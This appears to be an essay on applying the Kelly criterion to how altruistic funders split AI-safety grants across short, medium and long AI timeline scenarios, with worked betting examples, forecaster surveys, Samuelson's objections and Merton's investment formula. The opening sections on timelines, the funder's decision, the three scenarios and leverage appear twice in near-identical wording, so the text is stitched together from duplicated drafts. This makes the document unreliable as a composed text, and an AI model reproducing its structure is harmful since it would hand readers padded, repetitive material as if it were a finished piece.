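# Kelly bet sizing for altruistic funders under uncertain AI timelines

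## AI timelines, funders and the decision they face

An AI timeline is a view about how long it will be before artificial intelligence has transformative effects on the world. Philanthropic funders of work on the risks of advanced AI have to bet on such views, because some of that work is useful only if the transformation comes within a year or two, and some of it needs a decade. The Kelly criterion, a rule that gamblers and investors use to decide how much of their money to stake on a favourable bet, is one possible way to size these bets. It implies a particular attitude to risk, which may not suit someone who is giving the money away.

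A funder might have $100 million to spend on making the arrival of advanced AI go well. One applicant helps AI companies write and enforce their internal safety rules. This work can start next month, and if AI transforms the world in 2027, little else will be worth funding. Another applicant runs courses on AI safety for school pupils and undergraduates, few of whom will hold influential positions before the mid-2030s. Money given to one applicant can't go to the other, and the better choice depends on when AI transforms the world, which nobody knows.

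The funder has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. For example, a funder might hold a credence of one in four that the transformation comes very soon. To make the problem manageable, the funder sorts the possible futures into a few scenarios and gives each a credence.

The decision also depends on the funder's attitude to risk. Suppose the choice is between $50 million for certain and a fair coin toss that yields $100 million on heads and $25 million on tails. The toss is worth $62.5 million on average, so a risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the expected amount, takes it. If every doubling of the money does the same amount of extra good, the funder has no preference, because heads doubles the $50 million and tails halves it. Economists use curvature, written η (eta), to measure how fast extra money loses value. At η = 0, extra money never loses value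 and the funder is risk-neutral. At η = 1, value grows with the logarithm of money, which is the doubling case. At η = 2, the funder prefers any certain sum above $40 million to the coin toss.

### Three scenarios and the grants that suit them

The scenarios used from here on come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Each scenario is a date by which AI systems can do all AI research and development without human researchers. That threshold matters because AI that improves AI could sharply speed up progress, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion.

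In the short scenario, the date is the end of 2027. One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, in a world much like the present one, with no major US government investment in AI safety and no binding treaties. People who worry about AI risk would be fairly rich because of their stakes in AI companies, but they would be unable to spend most of the money in time. Suitable grants would build on what already exists, such as governance work inside AI companies or detailed plans for reducing risk with current techniques.

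The medium scenario puts the date at the end of 2035. By then AI will have had most of a decade to spread through the economy, and the leader might be a different company, a government project or China. Student outreach has time to work, as does backing candidates for state or junior national office, who can use those posts to reach more powerful ones.

In the long scenario, Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead in AI by the end of 2045. A funder who expected this scenario would have much more reason to build an AI safety research community in China, which takes years and matters more the later advanced AI arrives.

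Few grants are useful in only one scenario. Research planned around a 2027 timeline also trains people who could turn to other problems if timelines turn out to be longer. A popular argument for doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later is that there will only be a later if timelines are long. This has some merit, but it fails for the work that takes the most years, because a student recruited in 2033 will not be a senior official in 2035.

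Besides credences, the funder needs to know how much good a dollar would do if a given scenario turned out to be the real one, which Forethought calls leverage. People who lean towards short timelines point out that few others are preparing for them and that the risk of AI systems seizing control from humanity is higher. Forethought replies that longer timelines give money and understanding time to grow, and that a future without such a takeover may be worth more in the medium (2035) scenario than in the short (2027) one. The two people who made estimates for the note put its value 30–50% higher, mostly because a sudden breakthrough in 2027 makes it easier for a handful of people to grab power. On those numbers, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should favor the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

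Forethought thinks researchers who can start today may well clear that bar, but funders mostly don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. It therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent takeover focus on timelines closer to 2035. I would not rely heavily on the figures, and neither does Forethought, which says the same exercise on a different day could easily have favoured short timelines. The difficulty of spending quickly also matters less for a funder with $100 million than for one with $10 billion, although all funders compete for the same few good projects.

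## AI timelines, funders and the decision they face

An AI timeline is a view about how long it will be before artificial intelligence has transformative effects on the world. Philanthropic funders of work on the risks of advanced AI have to bet on such views, because some of that work is useful only if the transformation comes within a year or two, and some of it needs a decade. The Kelly criterion, a rule that gamblers and investors use to decide how much of their money to stake on a favourable bet, is one possible way to size those bets. It implies a particular attitude to risk, which may not suit someone who is giving the money away.

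A funder might have $100 million to spend on making the arrival of advanced AI go well. One applicant helps AI companies write and enforce their internal safety rules. This work can start next month, and little else would be worth funding if AI transforms the world in 2027. Another applicant runs courses on AI safety for school pupils and undergraduates, few of whom will hold any position of influence before the mid-2030s. Money given to one is unavailable to the other, and the better choice depends on when advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows.

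The funder has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. For example, a funder might have a credence of one in four that the transformation comes very soon. To make the problem manageable, the funder sorts the possible futures into a few scenarios and assigns a credence to each.

The decision also depends on the funder's attitude to risk. Suppose the choice is between $50 million for certain and a fair coin toss that yields $100 million on heads and $25 million on tails. The toss is worth $62.5 million on average, so a risk-neutral funder, who maximizes the expected amount, takes it. If every doubling of the money does the same amount of extra good, the funder has no preference, because heads doubles the $50 million and tails halves it. Economists use curvature, written η (eta), to measure how fast extra money loses value. At η = 0 extra money keeps its full value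 and the funder is risk-neutral. At η = 1 value grows with the logarithm of money, as in the doubling example. At η = 2 the funder prefers any certain sum above $40 million to the coin toss.

### Three scenarios and the grants that suit them

AI forecasts usually spread probability over many years, which makes them awkward to plan with. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses three scenarios instead. Each scenario sets a date by which AI systems can do all AI research and development without human researchers. That threshold matters because AI that improves AI could sharply speed up progress, in what people in the field call an intelligence explosion.

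In the short scenario, advanced AI arrives at the end of 2027. One of today's leading American companies very probably builds it first, in a world much like the present one, with no major US government investment in AI safety and no binding treaties. People who worry about AI risk would be fairly rich because of their stakes in AI companies, but they couldn't spend most of the money in time. The grants that suit this scenario rely on what already exists, such as governance work inside AI companies or detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques.

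The medium scenario puts the date at the end of 2035. By then, AI will have had most of a decade to spread through the economy, and the leader might be a different company, a government project or China. In this scenario, there is time for student outreach to work, and for backing candidates for state office or junior national office, who can use those posts to reach more powerful ones.

In the long scenario, Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead in AI by the end of 2045. A funder who expected this would have much more reason to build up an AI safety research community in China. Building one takes years and matters more the later the date.

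Few grants are useful in only one scenario. Research aimed at a 2027 timeline also trains people who could work on other problems if timelines turn out to be longer. Funders have some reason to do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, since there will only be a later if timelines are long. But this common argument fails for the work that needs the most years, because a student who joins a programme in 2033 will not be a senior official in 2035.

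Besides credences, the funder needs an estimate of how much good a dollar would do in each scenario if it turned out to be the real one, which Forethought calls leverage. People who lean towards short timelines point out that few others are preparing for them and that the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is higher. Forethought replies that longer timelines give money and understanding time to grow, and that a future without a takeover may be worth more in the medium case. The note's two estimates put the value of such a future 30–50% higher in the medium case than in the short one, mostly because a sudden breakthrough in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to grab power. On those numbers, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least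 about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Forethought thinks researchers who can start today may well clear that bar, but is less convinced that funders do, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. So it suggests that funders who want to prevent takeover focus closer to 2035. The figures are weak evidence, and Forethought readily admits that the same exercise on a different day could easily have favoured short timelines. Spending quickly is also less of a problem for a funder with $100 million than for one with $10 billion, although all funders compete for the same few good projects.

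### How far apart the forecasts are

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the charity Giving What We Can, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that because experts persistently disagree, everyone should consider a wide range of dates plausible. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

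Forecasters known for short timelines also have wide spreads. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for anything later. On this forecast, a funder who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

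Slow projects can keep most of their expected value when the probability of AI's arrival is spread over many years. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, and he gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

Comparing one forecaster with another is harder, because they are mostly forecasting different events. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians for an "Automated Coder", a milestone for one occupation. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

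In April and May, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast when AI would meet a far more demanding threshold. A commercial system would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. These forecasts warrant some caution because experts in general expected slower progress over the past 18 months than occurred, according to the tally of forecasts in Todd's *Recent AI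 progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

The newest forecasts are much earlier. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI, which is close to the threshold in Forethought's short scenario. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. That threshold resembles the expert panel's, so the two groups disagree about when such AI will arrive, not just how to define it. The book that kept 80% of its value on Ord's view would probably lose more than half its value under these newer forecasts.

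A report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, moved the group most. It estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it, and that even people in AI safety mostly expect the extreme dangers to be a few years off. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

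The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August, including the November ones, assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A funder who thinks governments or companies might deliberately slow it down should give 2027 a lower probability than the group's headline forecast does, even if they fully trust its model.

### An illustrative funder

Suppose the funder with $100 million reads all this and settles on the credences below, which are illustrative and not those of any actual forecaster.

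| Scenario | AI research fully automated by | Credence | A grant that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | end of 2027 | 25% | Governance work inside AI companies |
| Medium | end of 2035 | 45% | Student outreach, junior political candidates |
| Long | end of 2045 | 30% | A safety research community in China |

The 25% is a compromise, well below what Lifland and his colleagues now expect and well above Ord's view. Ord gives only 10% to the next three years, though for a threshold that probably comes somewhat later. For simplicity, each grant pays off only in its own scenario, and the three scenarios cover every possibility, so a date in 2060, or no date at all, falls under the long scenario.

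If a dollar did equal good in each scenario, a risk-neutral funder would put the entire $100 million on the medium scenario because it is the most likely. The funder would then have a 55% chance of achieving nothing useful. Most people find this reckless, and a risk-averse funder would spread the money across scenarios. But the usual reasons for caution come from personal finance, where people who lose everything must live with the loss. Philanthropists who back the wrong scenario keep their own standard of living, and other funders may have backed the right one. This raises the question of whether altruistic funders should tolerate more risk and make larger bets than Kelly's rule suggests.

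The other question is whether the funder should bet less because the 25% is itself uncertain, and if so, where the rest of the money should go. Another funder who had read the same material could have chosen 8% or 55% and cited respectable forecasters for either. Keeping the money in the bank is itself a bet on long timelines, since unspent money is of little use if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 but can still do a great deal of good if that happens in 2045.

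## How the Kelly criterion sizes a bet

The Kelly criterion is for a gambler who faces a series of favourable bets and decides how much of a bankroll to stake on each. Winnings go back into the bankroll and losses come out of it, so the stakes grow after a good run and shrink after a bad one.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, developed the rule while studying noisy communication lines. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything and double the bankroll with each game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but a single wrong message wipes out the bankroll, and one will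 eventually come. Kelly looked for the stake between nothing and everything that makes the bankroll grow fastest.

### The formula

Suppose a bet wins with probability p. A win pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, and a loss costs the whole stake. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of the bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After many rounds, the bankroll is the starting sum times a long string of these multipliers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the bettor can work with an average per round. That average is the growth rate:

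g(f) = p·ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f)

To find the best stake, raise f until the growth that a slightly larger stake adds through wins just equals the growth it costs through losses:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Multiplying out gives bf = pb − (1 − p), and dividing by b gives the Kelly fraction:

f = p − (1 − p)/b

The growth curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is its peak. If the formula gives a negative number, the bet is bad and the bettor should not take it.

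The quantity pb − (1 − p) is the average profit on each dollar staked, which gamblers call the edge. The Kelly fraction is the edge divided by the odds, so a large edge does not always justify a large stake. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) lists several bets with the same 14% edge. The Kelly stake is 14% of the bankroll at even money but only 2.8% at odds of 5 to 1, where the bettor loses about four times in five. In his most extreme case, a lottery player who picks unpopular numbers has an edge of 82.7%. Almost all of that edge comes from prizes the player will probably never win, and the Kelly stake for someone with $10 million is $65.

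### What happens to a bettor who stakes too much

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bettor can back heads at even money (b = 1), the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%. At that stake, the growth rate is 0.6·ln(1.2) + 0.4·ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0201, or roughly 2% per round.

The table shows how a $100 bankroll changes over 100 rounds at different stakes. Half of all bettors beat the median, which here is the result after exactly 60 heads. The average covers every possible sequence of flips, including the very lucky ones.

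| Stake each round | Growth rate | Median after 100 rounds | Average after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 0.0150 | $450 | $724 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 0.0201 | $749 | about $5,050 |
| 40% (double Kelly) | −0.0024 | $78 | about $220,000 |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | about $8.3 billion |

The bettor who stakes 40% has a favourable bet in every round but still typically ends up with less than they started with. At that stake, one win and one loss together leave the bettor with 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of their money, a 16% loss. A typical run of 100 rounds has 40 such pairs and 20 wins left over. Those 20 wins multiply the money about 837 times, but the 40 pairs shrink it by a factor of about 1,070. At a 20% stake, each pair reduces the money by only 4%, and the 20 leftover wins more than make up for those losses.

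A win paired with a loss shrinks the bankroll by the square of the stake f, while the leftover wins grow it roughly in proportion to f. For this coin, the growth rate at small stakes is therefore close to 0.2f − f²/2, a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at f = 20% and returns to zero at f = 40%. The exact growth rate falls back to zero just under 39%, so double Kelly comes out slightly negative in the table.

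The far end of this curve is staking the entire bankroll every round. If the bettor does this on heads for 20 rounds, expected wealth grows by 20% per round, to 38 times the starting sum. But a single tail loses everything, and the chance of 20 heads in a row is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about one in 27,000. A bettor who gets all 20 turns $100 into about $105 million. A Kelly bettor's expected wealth after the same 20 rounds is only 2.2 times the starting sum, and the median result is about 1.5 times.

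The Kelly bettor can lose money too. The chance of getting 11 heads or fewer in 20 flips is about 40%, and even 11 heads leaves the bankroll a fraction of a percent below where it started.

### Fractional Kelly

Many bettors find the full Kelly stake too volatile and bet a fixed fraction of it, such as half. Betting half the Kelly stake is the same as keeping half the bankroll in cash and betting the other half at the Kelly rate, then rebalancing after each round.

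Betting somewhat less than the Kelly fraction gives up fairly little growth. A bettor who stakes a share c of the Kelly fraction gets roughly c(2 − c) of the maximum growth rate, so half Kelly keeps about 75% of it and quarter Kelly about 44%. The formula also applies above the Kelly fraction, where one and a half times Kelly keeps about 75% and double Kelly keeps nothing. A bettor who is unsure whether to bet above or below the Kelly fraction should therefore bet below it, since half Kelly grows about as fast as one and a half times Kelly, with much smaller swings.

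Ziemba illustrates the added safety of smaller bets with a blackjack player who has a 2% advantage. At full Kelly, the player has a 67% chance of doubling the bankroll before losing half of it. The chance rises to 89% at half Kelly and falls to 50% at double Kelly.

He also describes a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, run 1,000 times from a starting bankroll of $1,000. The median final bankroll was $17,269 at full Kelly and $8,043 at half Kelly. Full Kelly ended above $100,000 in 166 runs, compared with one run for half Kelly, but it also ended below $1,000 in 130 runs, compared with 46 for half Kelly. The worst full Kelly run ended with $18.

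Kelly's rule leads to such swings because it often calls for very large stakes. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, name these stakes as its main disadvantage and the highest long-run growth rate as its main advantage. Ziemba gives the example of an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling over two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake is 97.5% of the bankroll, but Pabrai put in 10%. He had other investments available and, as Ziemba notes, the probabilities may have been wrong, which is a separate reason to bet less than full Kelly.

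### The horse race

So far, the bettor has chosen between a single bet and cash. Kelly also considered a setting where exactly one of several outcomes will happen and the bettor can bet on all of them at once. This is closer to the position of a funder with several timeline scenarios.

Suppose horse s wins with probability p(s), and a dollar on it returns α(s) dollars if it wins, including the original dollar. The bettor spreads the whole bankroll over the horses, with a share a(s) on each. If horse s wins, the bankroll becomes a(s)·α(s) times what it was. The growth rate is the sum over all the horses of p(s)·ln(a(s)·α(s)), and the logarithm splits this into two parts:

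g = Σ p(s)·ln a(s) + Σ p(s)·ln α(s)

The bettor controls only the shares, which appear only in the first sum. The odds add a fixed amount to the growth rate whatever the bettor does. The first sum is highest when a(s) = p(s), so a bettor who thinks a horse has a 30% chance of winning puts 30% of the bankroll on it. As Kelly noted, the gambler ignores the posted odds.

A Kelly bettor who spreads the whole bankroll across the horses in a race bets on each in proportion to its chance of winning, even when a bet loses money on average. Suppose three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and return 2, 4 and 4 dollars per dollar bet. The bettor puts 20% of the bankroll on the third horse, although a dollar bet on it returns 80 cents on average. The bankroll stays the same if the first horse wins, grows by 20% if the second wins and shrinks by 20% if the third wins. The bettor would get the same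 results by keeping 80% in cash and betting 10% on each of the first two horses, so the bet on the third horse is part of a roundabout way of holding cash.

When the track takes no cut, a bettor can ignore the odds and stake a share p(s) of the bankroll on each horse, where p(s) is the probability that horse s wins. Having to bet the whole bankroll is no restriction in this case, because money spread across all the horses in proportion to 1/α(s), where α(s) is the payout per dollar staked, comes back in full whichever horse wins. When the track takes a cut, spreading money this way loses some of it, so the bettor does better to hold cash, and the stakes depend on the odds. Kelly's method is then to rank the horses by p(s)·α(s), work out the share c of the bankroll to keep as cash, and stake p(s) − c/α(s) on each horse near the top of the ranking. With one horse worth backing, the stake reduces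 to f = p − (1 − p)/b, where b is the profit per dollar staked if the horse wins. With several, the bettor may still back a horse whose average return is slightly below a dollar per dollar staked, because it pays out when the others lose.

In every version of the race, a risk-neutral bettor would instead put all their money on the horse with the highest p(s)·α(s). In the example, that is the second horse, and they would go broke 70% of the time. Their choice depends heavily on the odds, and they would move everything to another horse if its odds became a little better.

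### Why should anyone follow the rule?

The formula gives the stake that maximises the growth rate. For most of the time since Kelly wrote, people have argued about whether a bettor should want to maximise it.

Kelly thought the rule had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Over enough rounds, the share of wins settles near its expected value, and with probability one the Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead of any bettor who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Kelly noted that this relies on reinvesting. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he wrote, the gambler should put the dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, because his winnings would then add up rather than multiply.

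The statistician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that Kelly betting minimises the expected time to reach a very large sum. It also gives the highest median wealth over many rounds, and with enough rounds it gives the highest wealth at any other fixed percentile. For example, suppose two large groups start with the same money and get the same bets, but only one group uses Kelly. In a long enough game, the person at the 10th percentile of the Kelly group will be richer than the person at the 10th percentile of the other group.

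Kelly betting can take a very long time to outperform smaller bets. With the 60% coin, a Kelly bettor is ahead of a half-Kelly bettor only about 70% of the time after 100 rounds and about 94% of the time after 1,000. If both start with $100, the 5th-percentile outcome after 100 rounds is $29 for the Kelly bettor and $90 for the half-Kelly bettor. The Kelly bettor is ahead at that percentile only after more than 1,000 rounds.

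The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of the Kelly criterion but disagreed with the advice to follow it. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he conceded that the Kelly bettor will beat him "with odds that go to one", but he wanted to bet according to his own taste for risk, and his aim was not to be ahead most of the time. He had made a similar point in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) about people who turn down one favourable bet but would accept a hundred of them because they'd almost certainly come out ahead. He argued that bettors should also consider how good or bad each outcome would be, weighted by its probability, so someone who hates losing $100 should think about the small chance of losing $10,000.

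Samuelson illustrated this in letters to Ziemba with three investors who differ only in the curvature of their utility, which is how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. In each period, a stock either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Tom has a curvature of 0.5, Dick has a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), and Harriet has a curvature of 2. If they can mix stock and cash, Tom puts everything in the stock, Dick half and Harriet two-ninths. Dick is the Kelly investor, and over a long enough run he will almost certainly end up richer than the other two.

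Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to copy him. By her own utility function, one round of Dick's portfolio is worth the same as holding cash, while one round of her own portfolio is worth a certain gain of 11%. Copying Dick therefore costs her the equivalent of 10% of her wealth in a single round. Tom also loses the equivalent of 10% if he copies Dick, because Dick's portfolio takes too little risk for him. These losses compound, and copying Dick for ten rounds is as bad for Harriet and Tom as throwing away 65% of their starting money. More rounds make it worse. So a long horizon doesn't make the rule suitable for people who don't share Dick's utility function, even though Dick becomes ever more likely to be the richest of the three.

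Samuelson's view, which he repeated in *The backward art of investing money*, was that only people with logarithmic utility should maximise long-run growth.

### Why an expected-value maximiser is unmoved

The case for growth is least persuasive to a bettor who wants the highest expected amount of money. Such a risk-neutral bettor would put everything on the 60% coin in each of the 20 rounds. This plan loses to Kelly in more than 99.99% of cases, but in the rest it pays $105 million, which raises the average to about $3,800, against $219 for Kelly. The risk-neutral bettor accepts almost certain ruin in exchange for that higher average, so going broke would give them no reason to regret the plan.

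Thinking ahead to all 20 rounds does not lead a bettor who maximises expected money to stake less, although people sometimes argue that it would. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why. When rounds are independent, the expected final bankroll is the starting money multiplied by the expected return of each round. The bettor maximises this product by maximising each factor, which means staking everything every time. The post's author had expected that a long series of bets would push most reasonable people towards Kelly whatever their final goal, but gave up the idea on learning that a whole family of utility functions, not just the linear one, treats each round as if it were the last.

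The post also responds to more sophisticated defences of Kelly betting. Optimising for the median in general means ignoring how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. The physicist Ole Peters argues that because a person lives through only one sequence of events, they should care about the average over time, not the average over everything that might have happened. The two averages do differ. With the 60% coin and a 40% stake, the average over possibilities grows by 8% per round while a single bettor's money slowly shrinks. But wealth that keeps growing has no stable average over time, so Peters has to average some other quantity. He picks the growth per round, and the post objects that this is suspiciously close to taking a logarithm without justifying it.

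*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies people who choose a strategy once and follow it over a long horizon. It finds that for nearly all utility functions with constant curvature, the best strategy depends on extremely unlikely runs of luck. Extremely lucky runs matter most when the curvature is below 1, because they would bring so much wealth, and extremely unlucky runs matter most when it is above 1. The typical run determines the best strategy only when the curvature is exactly 1, which is the Kelly bettor's logarithmic utility.

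So anyone with constant curvature bets like a Kelly bettor who has the wrong probabilities. The stakes for the 60% coin are as follows.

| Curvature (η) | Best stake | Chance of heads at which this would be the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.1% | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 69% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

All four bettors agree that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The risk-neutral bettor acts as if heads were certain because the case where every toss is heads contributes all of the expected value. The table also gives a rough rule for fractional Kelly: divide the Kelly stake by the curvature. Half Kelly suits a bettor with a curvature of about 2, and double Kelly suits one with a curvature of about 0.5. Ziemba says that nobody should bet more than full Kelly, because beyond that point both growth and safety fall. Tom is right to ignore this warning because it applies only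 to bettors who want nothing besides growth and safety, and he wants something else.

### How much is left of the case for Kelly

Ziemba calls Samuelson's objections theoretically correct but replies that they have little bearing on how investors use the rule. He also cites Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who agreed with Samuelson that Kelly betting is not the best strategy for an investor with a non-logarithmic utility function over final wealth, however long the game. But Markowitz showed that if the investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved, Kelly betting becomes optimal as the game gets longer. This result assumes a different goal, so it supports Kelly betting only for investors who care about growth rates.

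Samuelson's side has the better logical argument. Nobody has found a way to get from "you will almost certainly end up richer" to "you should do this" without assuming something about how much the rare exceptions matter, which is what a utility function describes.

*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* ends up defending the rule indirectly. Most people don't want the all-in strategy that maximises expected money, with its one winner in 27,000, and Kelly's stakes look sensible to them, so their utility is probably closer to logarithmic than to linear. There is also some independent evidence that people's wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm that ran a betting experiment with a biased coin, similarly says that expected value keeps rising with the stake, but the outcomes become so lopsided that anyone averse to risk will stop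 well short of 100%.

The indirect defence is good enough for someone managing their own savings. It is weaker for money meant for other people, because a person could reasonably refuse to bet their own house on the 60% coin and still be willing to bet much more than 20% of a charitable fund on it.

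## Which timeline bets meet Kelly's conditions: grants and investments

Samuelson's objection holds even when a bet fits Kelly's setting perfectly, and many timeline bets don't. The growth argument is that a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than anyone who stakes a different fraction. It has four conditions, the first two being that winnings return to the bankroll and that there are many rounds. Third, the rounds can't all depend on one event, because then a thousand would average out no better than one. Fourth, the bettor has to know the odds, because they determine the right stake.

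### Grants

Suppose the funder with $100 million gives $5 million to the applicant who works on AI companies' safety rules. The funder then has $95 million whether or not the work succeeds, though the world is safer if it does. A grant of a share f multiplies the bankroll by 1 − f either way, so the bankroll grows fastest when f is zero, and a funder who took the growth argument literally would never make a grant.

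A timeline bet depends on when AI research becomes fully automated, which happens only once, so a large foundation's hundreds of grants don't count as many rounds of betting. Suppose, for illustration, that the credences are 25% for the short scenario, 45% for the medium and 30% for the long. A Kelly bettor splits the money in those proportions. A rival who ignores the short scenario and splits the money 60/40 between the other two has more on the winning scenario 75% of the time, and so would probably beat the Kelly bettor in a single round. Over many rounds, the rival would eventually lose everything and the Kelly bettor would pull ahead for good.

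Counting each year as a separate round does little to meet Kelly's conditions, because grants produce a return only in the year advanced AI arrives. A funder can revise their credences every year, but if advanced AI doesn't arrive in a given year, grants aimed at that year return nothing and grants aimed at later years remain undecided.

Making more grants for the same scenario doesn't spread the risk either. Suppose a funder makes 25 grants of $1 million, each with a 40% chance of working if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and no chance otherwise. If the probability of automation by then is 25%, each grant has a 10% chance overall. If the grants were independent, the expected number of successes would be 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a 93% chance of at least one. Because they all depend on the same date, the standard deviation is 4.5 and the chance of at least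 one success is only 25%, though the expected number is still 2.5. Splitting the money into 250 smaller grants would leave the chance of at least one success at 25%.

The probability of winning is also unknown, since forecasters put the chance of the short scenario, or something close to it, anywhere from about 10% to more than half. The payoff is just as uncertain. A funder can't look up how much good a dollar of governance work would do in 2027, as a bettor can look up the odds at a racetrack, and nobody will settle the bet afterwards. If advanced AI arrives and things go well, the grantee may or may not have made the difference. Funders also can't check an estimated advantage over thousands of hands, as a blackjack player can.

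So the growth argument gives a funder no reason to size grants by Kelly's rule. The argument from logarithmic value can still apply, because it doesn't depend on repeated bets. If each doubling of the money spent on a scenario does the same amount of extra good, whichever scenario is real, then the expected good depends on the same sum as in the horse race, Σ p(s)·ln a(s). Splitting the budget in proportion to credence is then best, even for a single round of grants that returns no money. Whether the returns to grants diminish at that rate is an empirical question about the supply of good projects.

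### Grants that bring money back

Some grants bring in money, though it rarely goes back to the account that made the grant. A good track record attracts other donors. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started and mostly fund, took AI safety seriously years before most philanthropists did. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* lists it, along with the OpenAI Foundation, as a likely main vehicle for the money that AI companies' staff and founders plan to give away. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that outside donors have already given over $300 million in recent years towards its work on global health and wellbeing.

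That is about 4% of the roughly $7 billion the organisation has given away, so most of the stake has not come back. The new AI fortunes could raise the figure a great deal.

Reputation is worth less to a funder who backs short timelines, because if they turn out to be right, there is little time left to raise money from impressed donors. A funder who is right about long timelines has years to do so. Credit can come sooner if events start to resemble the forecast before the predicted date, but a funder whose forecast is a few years too early may simply look wrong.

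Grants to organisations that raise money or advise donors come closest to the bets Kelly described. Such an organisation can bring in more money than it costs, sometimes within a year. The winnings go to other people, so the comparison holds only for a funder who counts the money of everyone with similar aims as one bankroll.

### Merton's formula for investments

Money the funder has not yet given away is different, because investment gains go back into the bankroll. Prices change every trading day, so there are many rounds of betting. An index fund spreads its risk over thousands of companies, although they tend to fall together in a crash. The long history of stock prices gives at least a rough idea of the odds.

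The economist Robert Merton worked out in 1969 how an investor should divide money between a safe asset, such as short-term government bonds, and a risky one, such as a stock index fund. Write r for the safe rate, μ for the expected return on stocks, and σ for their volatility, which is the standard deviation of their yearly return. The square of the volatility is the variance. An investor who keeps a share f in stocks and constantly rebalances gets a growth rate of

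g(f) = r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2

The last term is the same penalty that ruined the bettor who staked 40% on the coin. Growth is highest when f = (μ − r)/σ². An investor with curvature η gives the penalty η times as much weight, which leads to Merton's share:

f = (μ − r)/(η·σ²)

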